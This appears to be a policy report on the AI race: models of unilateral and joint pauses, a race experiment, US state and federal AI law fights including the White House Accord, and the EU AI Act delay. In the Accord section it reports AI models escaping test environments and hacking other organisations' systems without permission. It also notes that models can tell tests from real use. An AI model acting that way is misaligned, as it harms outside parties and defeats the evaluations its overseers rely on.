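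In this model, a year's pause by the leader alone cuts the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, while a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27 per cent. This is a stronger case for pausing alone than the model of companies offers, but it depends on Gan's assumption that the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed at the same level of capability.

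Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles its speed, so a follower at 13 per cent of the leader's speed would have roughly a 58th of the leader's research compute. The United States actually has about seven times as much total compute as China. Gan also calculated that a follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. A realistic figure for China probably lies between 4.4 and 12 months, so the United States could pause for less time than the main example suggests before China caught up.

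Slowing only one country can also backfire. When Gan capped the monthly risk that the leader's labs could take, the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe fell, but the worldwide chance rose because the follower had time to catch up at the stage when both countries' systems were most dangerous.

A joint pause avoids this problem but tempts each side to cheat. Gan gives each government the following payoffs, in arbitrary units:

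| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A government gains by advancing whatever its rival does, yet both are better off if both pause. Monitoring can solve this problem if it is likely enough to expose cheating while the other side still has time to respond. That time shrinks during the pause because both countries' compute continues to grow. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, but after two years of compliance it would need less than six months.

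Monitoring therefore has to intensify, and eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible. Gan admits that the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence. The results depend even more on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its development safely. If the other country's programme remains dangerous, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 7 per cent.

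Countries could trade restraint for knowledge instead of simply stopping development. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI named after the UN's nuclear agency, describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to develop one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if each side gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. It would be hard to combine with export controls, which are meant to keep knowledge and equipment from the follower.

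Whether any of this applies to the United States and China depends on how much they think the winner will gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hurts both countries whoever causes it, so the danger does not affect either country's decision about whether to move first, which depends only on its fear of coming second. If a government believes that coming second would be infinitely bad, no amount of danger will slow it down, but the assumption of an infinite loss largely guarantees this conclusion.

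Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the first country to build AGI might not gain a decisive advantage, and that the fear of a rival gaining one is as good a reason to cooperate as to race. In terms of the earlier model, a smaller advantage from winning means less enmity and a safer leader. Politicians may therefore make the race more dangerous just by describing second place as a catastrophe.

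China may not be racing to build AGI, since its published plans put industry first. Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to avoid provoking a race. If China is not racing, a model with two determined racers describes a possible future better than it describes the present.

### An experiment with paired players

The models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people actually do. They recruited participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant ran an imaginary company in competition with one other, under these rules:

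- In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.
- Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.
- The company that had gone furthest won 100 points. Tied companies shared them.
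- A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all its points. The chance was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe.

The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, but people chose it almost equally often at both levels. The researchers also expected that a person's taste for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

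The researchers added the 10 per cent level after seeing the early results. Unsafe choices were more common at this level than at either higher level, so people did respond to risk to some extent. One caption in the paper reverses this result, but the accompanying statistics are clear.

The rules may explain why maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent produced the same behaviour. A player needs to be only half a step ahead to win the whole prize, and the difference between the two risks hardly matters to someone who chooses Unsafe only once. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe can expect 59 points. A single Unsafe choice raises that to about 99 points when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, and to about 103 when it is 60.

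After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last choice was 0.607 (p = 0.002). This means that a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8, which would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

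The evidence that falling behind made people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead made fewer Unsafe choices in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the result was not significant in another that left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). Both results apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead made slightly more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

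The tendency to copy a rival is the finding most likely to apply to states, which also watch and respond to each other. Copying can spread either caution or risk-taking. In the researchers' computer simulations, the most successful strategy at a 90 per cent risk was to begin with Safe and then copy the rival, while at 10 per cent it was to play Unsafe throughout. A government that made developers pay heavily for accidents might therefore help caution spread.

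Other features of the experiment do not carry over well to the AI race. The players were individuals who could not negotiate, pass laws or inspect each other's work. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, and only if that player won or tied. A losing player therefore risked very little by playing Unsafe, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the loser too. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself made people less careful.

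Governments also differ from the players in the models because they rarely choose a safety level for an AI system. They set laws, subsidies and export rules, and companies then decide how careful to be within them. A government cuts corners mostly by weakening or delaying regulation, which none of these models represents directly.

### Whether competition rewards reliability

In all these models, safety is a disadvantage in the race, but a company also competes by offering a product that works. One commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, objected to Armstrong and colleagues' model by arguing that AI systems have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. Even Stafford and colleagues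 accept that designing a weapon to beat a rival can sometimes also reduce shared risks.

In the original model, each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. If customers reward reliability, extra sales make up part of that loss. Halving the net loss doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the chance of disaster would then fall from 50 per cent to zero. If sales made up the whole loss, nobody would have a reason to skip precautions.

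Gan's model of companies excludes this possibility. Revenue from customers does not affect the labs' choices, so a lab cannot gain by earning a reputation for safety. The experiment excludes it too, because Unsafe always has the higher payoff in the short run. So neither is evidence against the argument.

Reliability and safety overlap only partly, however. Customers notice when a coding assistant deletes files or a chatbot invents a legal case, and they can switch to a competitor. But they cannot easily tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would behave differently once it had more power. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities too. A company that caused a catastrophe would also pay for only a small part of the damage.

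The strength of the argument also depends on the kind of race. In a contest for market share, suppliers need repeat customers and lose them if their products have a record of failures. A government that wants the world to run on American or Chinese technology therefore has a commercial reason to insist on safe products. In a race to be first to AGI, a competitor might win before customers had time to judge its products. The optimists' case is helped by the fact that the race to sell AI is more evident than the race to AGI in current Chinese policy and in much of American policy.

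Companies' behaviour gives the argument limited support. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, according to Bengio and colleagues, although few laws required it. They may have wanted to reassure customers, avoid regulation or simply prevent harm. Most such commitments remain voluntary, so a company can weaken its plan if a competitor pulls ahead.

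## The United States: state AI laws, federal pre-emption and the White House Accord

American politicians have used the race with China mainly as a reason to stop states from regulating AI. Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written hundreds of their own, on subjects from election deepfakes to the safety of frontier models. The Trump administration wants federal pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state ones. Congress had not agreed to this by early December 2026. By then, California and New York had passed safety laws for the largest developers, and six companies had signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

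### The Biden order and the Senate vote

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and three days later signed a replacement that made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, but on grounds of regulation and ideology, because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas".

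In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to their budget bill. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down while China advanced. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Members of both parties and Republican governors had objected on grounds of child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

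Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, who had both spoken in May of winning against China, voted to remove the moratorium. Sharing that goal evidently did not mean senators agreed about who should regulate AI. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz had led the effort to keep the moratorium, and its supporters gave up only after a compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed the day before.

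In November 2025, Republicans again tried to pre-empt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In a social media post, Trump called for a single federal standard and warned, "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race." Congress again declined to act.

### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and state regulation as an obstacle to winning. An executive order cannot override a state law; only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations based on them can. Trump therefore told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some leftover federal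 broadband grants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). According to AGORA's summary, the AI Action Plan had already proposed tying federal funds to a state's "AI climate".

The federal government first challenged a state AI law by joining a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026. The suit sought to block a 2024 Colorado law that would have made companies assess and manage the risk of discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The challenge did not concern China. A court can strike down a state law for violating equal protection, but not because the law might help a foreign competitor.

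Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled. Under the new version, which takes effect in January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system helps decide whether they get, for example, a job or a loan. Companies must also explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but companies had criticised the original law from the start, and the state had already postponed it.

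The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, tried another approach in July 2026 by proposing a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would have no force where it conflicts with federal rules. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state laws. By late November no court had decided whether either the task force or the FTC was right.

Only Congress could settle the matter quickly, and in March 2026 the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer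 Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These cover most of what California and New York have done about frontier models. States could still enforce their general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

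### The laws in California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 100 septillion operations to train a model, about as many as a recent frontier model takes. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns.

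New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. After legislators agreed to amend it, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order against state laws. The agreed version also covers developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish their safety measures and report incidents. Illinois has since passed its own law for the largest developers.

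Companies disagreed about the state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI lobbied for a federal approach and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version of New York's law but said they would prefer a national one.

Both states ended up with weaker rules than their legislators had first passed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test large models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI had argued for federal rules instead, citing AI's importance for American competitiveness. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost, not by how people used them, but he also stressed that California is home to most of the leading AI companies. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure, and its sponsors dropped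 a requirement for outside audits before it passed.

The RAISE Act changed even more. The original text barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The agreed version drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said the act would help China win the race. But Hochul said the changes were meant to create a common standard with California.

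Concern about conflicting state rules therefore influenced the text more clearly than concern about China did. Opponents often argued that conflicting state laws would help China, so nobody can separate the two effects completely.

### The White House Accord

The federal government changed its approach to AI safety in 2026. In May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first "in a bid to beat China". Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that the administration then drew up a voluntary scheme, under an order of 2 June, in which companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

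A series of safety failures followed. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September 2026, the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

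The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord at the White House, along with Brockman for OpenAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later announcements list SpaceX as the signatory. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

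1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

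The Accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Under the Accord's text, Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law.

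| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (agreed version) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Companies must publish one and follow it | Companies must publish one | Companies promised a timetable for controls |
| Incident reports to government | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Not among the four layers |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Promised |
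| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The Accord goes further than either state law on audits, but only the states can punish a company. Their fines are small for the largest developers. OpenAI expected to spend about $1 million on compute every ten minutes in 2026. SB 53 could still give the Accord some legal force, because if a signatory writes its new controls into the safety framework it publishes in California, the state can fine it for not following them. A federal law that cancelled SB 53 would remove this means of enforcement.

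Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The audits could find dangerous flaws, but none of the commitments limits how fast the companies develop their models. In Gan's model of the AI race, audits alone do not slow companies down.

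#### Deadlines and auditors

The Accord originally set no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had announced in October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

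The companies set no deadline for the auditors, so a board committee that meets in January may review a company's plans and new standards before any auditor has tested how they work.

The quality of the auditors is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in the deal. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them. The question is still fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

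Biden's administration had the same difficulty in 2023, when it obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, including every later signatory of the Accord except xAI. O'Brien and Miller reported that some of those commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. A voluntary agreement is weak evidence that a government opposes regulation, since Biden imposed reporting duties by executive order three months after the first commitments. Trump, by contrast, has so far presented self-policing as sufficient.

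### A new official name for AI

Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and most other documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump had earlier polled his social media followers, and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes favoured the name over "superior intelligence".

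The White House said that the new term, Super Intelligence (SI), better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". SI means anything that federal law already classes as AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. A program that recommends films therefore counts as SI. AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider.

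The two meanings of "superintelligence" could cause problems in legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, which in the administration's vocabulary would mean banning all AI. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term, and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu said Congress would do the same from 2027, except when referring to the most advanced systems. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that federal agencies still use both terms. The federal order promotes American technology but has little effect on whether the United States stays ahead of China.

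### How much the race explains

Officials and lobbyists often cited China, but other motives could have produced most of the same decisions. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order before DeepSeek's success alarmed Washington. AI companies would want one light set of national rules even if China had no AI industry, because following many different state laws is expensive. The administration also has a general interest in expanding federal and presidential power over the states, and Colorado's law conflicted with its views on discrimination.

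The administration's trade policy gives another reason for doubt. In January 2026, a month after ordering the campaign against state laws, it opened the way for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Those chips would help Chinese developers far more directly than a reporting requirement in California would. The two decisions are hard to defend together unless officials define winning the race as gaining market share.

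The timing of the 2026 change also counts against the race with China as its main cause. The best Chinese models were only months behind that year, so if fear of China had driven officials' decisions, they should have been less willing to add safety checks. Instead they added testing and audits as AI became more capable and the companies disclosed serious incidents. Concern about the race may still have influenced the form of these checks, since all are voluntary and none slows development.

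The race with China may have its greatest effect on rules that legislators never passed. Legislators can look weak if they remove a strict provision because companies dislike it, and keeping America ahead of China gives them a patriotic reason to remove it. The removal of New York's proposed ban on dangerous releases is consistent with both this motive and ordinary lobbying, and the public evidence cannot show how much each contributed.

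The same argument can also support regulation. Newsweek reported in September that competition with China was producing unusually broad agreement in Congress on AI legislation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). A member of Congress who wants a national safety standard can present it as a way to help American companies compete.

### What the 2026 elections may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differences between state laws to persist, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

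On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" for the FRONTIER Act, under which federal law would set a minimum for every state and states could keep more protective rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could survive wherever they are stricter than the federal law. Someone would still have to decide which rule is "more protective" when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports and federal law requires more detailed ones.

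A federal minimum would also leave AI companies without the uniform rules they have asked for, so they may have less reason to support the bill. Trump could veto it, and Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority in each house required to override him. In the meantime, the Justice Department's task force can continue to challenge state laws in court, because Trump created it without a vote in Congress.

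## The European Union: the delay of the AI Act's obligations

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a general AI law, but it has postponed a large part of it. Under the AI Act of 2024, rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days before that date moved the start to December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028, but kept the duties on developers of the largest models in place. Officials blamed late technical standards but also presented the changes as a way to make European companies more competitive.

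### What the AI Act requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places few duties on most others. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to AI used in listed areas, including employment, education, essential services, policing and border control. They also apply to safety-related AI in products that already need independent approval, such as some medical devices and lifts. Companies selling either kind must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it. The rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed areas and 2 August 2027 for products.

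Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10 septillion operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

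### From Draghi to the Paris summit

The political mood began to change soon after the Act came into force. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. The report called for €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year, cheaper energy, a more unified market and simpler rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) quotes its warning that excessive regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". Regulation was only one of the weaknesses Draghi identified, but easing it would cost less than making up the shortage of investment.

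The AI Action Summit in Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025, made the change more visible. Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had focused on safety, while the French hosts gave more attention to investment. US Vice-President JD Vance told the meeting that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and criticised the EU's rules on online platforms and personal data. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government raised a different objection from Vance's, saying that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security.

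On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Officials must have prepared the programme earlier, so the speech itself cannot have caused the decision.

Pressure on the Commission grew during 2025. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. In September Draghi proposed pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The Commission proposed its own delay on 19 November.

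### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. The Council and the European Parliament accepted most of the delay but restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to remove.

| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed areas | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or other aids are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
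| High-risk AI in products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards or other aids are ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure sufficient knowledge | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
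| Registering systems in listed areas that their makers consider not high-risk | Required | Not required | Required, with fewer details |
| AI-generated sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | AI systems for making them banned since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | No delay | No delay |

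Parliament adopted its version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Talks with the Council then stalled over the overlap with product-safety law, as the European Outdoor Group's *Co-legislators reach provisional agreement on Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. The agreement of 7 May removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must instead add comparable requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

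The final dates are the latest the Commission's proposal would have allowed. Companies will have until December 2027 to comply, even if the standards are ready early that year. The rules will then start whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators amend the Act again.

For some products, the delay could become permanent. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same model. A company could therefore launch a recruitment system in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements. Developers who update their software frequently may lose the exemption quickly, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the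 same.

### Industry, civil society and governments

Businesses generally welcomed the delay, but they disagreed about its form. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the rules to start only once standards and guidance were available. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates and proposed the same dates that became law. Telecom companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that European banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, also welcomed the extra time.

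Consumer and human-rights groups objected that people would remain unprotected for longer. They also opposed the Commission's plan to end registration for systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk, because outsiders would find it harder to check those judgements. The EU's data-protection authorities supported the general aim of the reform but made the same objection. Parliament and the Council kept a shorter form of registration. The disability organisation EDF (2026) says the final law still weakens human-rights protections and gives greater priority to companies' interests.

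Governments mostly argued over details. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark and Ireland supported fixed dates because companies could plan around them. Spain proposed the ban on sexual deepfakes, while Finland warned that adding new bans could delay the whole law until too close to August. Estonia used competition to defend a rule, as some politicians did in the American debate. It wanted companies to keep some responsibility for training their staff, arguing that knowledge of AI is "necessary for competitiveness".

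Some critics think the reform was too timid. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Most of the postponed requirements will eventually apply in their original form, but a delay of 12 to 16 months is still a substantial benefit to companies with products ready to sell.

### The duties on the largest models

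The amending law does not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these duties across the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, order a developer to withdraw one and impose fines. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

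Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with OpenAI's current annual revenue rate of $40 billion could owe up to $1.2 billion. That is far above the maximum in California's SB 53, so the European penalty gives companies a much stronger reason to comply if the Commission is willing to use it.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet their duties. Its safety chapter covers risks such as help with biological weapons and the loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code and give it general validity across the EU, which slightly weakens the Commission's position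 with companies that refuse to sign.

In other ways, the Omnibus gave the Commission more power. The AI Office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of them transferred from other work.

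The 10-septillion threshold may also miss capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, used too little compute for the automatic presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to make the case itself. It will need to use that power more often as developers learn to do more with less compute.

### Late standards or competition

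The official explanation is that companies could not reasonably comply without harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate, into specific checks. A company that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what the law requires.

The standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. Even without foreign competition, starting the high-risk rules in August 2026 would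 have been difficult.

But late standards explain only part of the Omnibus. They do not explain why it eased the rules for medium-sized companies or weakened the duty to train staff, which needed no technical standard and had applied since February 2025. The Commission estimated that its proposal could save businesses €429.5 million a year. Weakening the training duty accounted for €222.75 million of that, more than the delay did.

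Officials also said they wanted to help European companies compete. The Commission's explanation of its proposal began with competitiveness and the burden of regulation before turning to the late standards. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the final law "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The same announcement traces the wider simplification programme to the reports by Draghi and another former Italian prime minister, Enrico Letta.

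The timing fits both explanations for the delay, missing standards and political pressure. When the Commission refused a pause in July 2025, the standards bodies had already missed their first deadline. By November they had missed another, but Draghi and Trump had also increased the pressure. The Commission did not publish an impact assessment comparing its proposal with a shorter delay, because it considered the changes "technical in nature". This makes it hard to tell how much of the delay the missing standards required.

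The evidence that Washington caused the delay is weaker. Trump and Vance complained mainly about European rules for American technology companies, but the Omnibus kept the duties on the largest models and gave the AI Office more power over the systems built on them. Five days after the Commission's proposal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was still asking the EU to relax its digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. American pressure may still have strengthened the case for simplification in Brussels.

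The case also differs from the safety races in the formal models. A government afraid of losing a race to AGI would probably relax the rules for frontier models first. The EU instead delayed rules that mainly protect people from discrimination and unsafe products. One reason may be that most frontier developers are American, so looser rules for them would do little to help European companies. Competition for markets seems to have influenced the EU more than fear of a rival's AGI.

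### Whether the Act holds back European AI

The high-risk rules have never applied, so the cost of complying with them cannot have caused Europe to fall behind in AI. The duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when American companies were already far ahead. Both sets of rules also cover foreign companies that sell in the EU, so Mistral has no special burden there compared with OpenAI.

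A shortage of capital is a better explanation. According to Draghi's report, the EU accounted for 5 per cent of the venture capital raised worldwide, compared with 52 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for China. The €429.5 million a year that the Commission hoped to save businesses is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invest in six hours. It is also less than a large gigafactory could lose by opening a year late, if American cost estimates apply. Expensive electricity and slow grid connections add to the problem, as they do for the gigafactories.

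The European market of about 450 million people is also only partly unified. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that barriers between member states were equivalent to a 110 per cent tariff on services. The method may exaggerate the barriers, but an AI company expanding from France to Poland still faces another language, different contract law and different public buyers. The AI Act reduces part of this problem by setting one law where there might have been 27 national ones. American companies similarly want one federal law to replace state laws.

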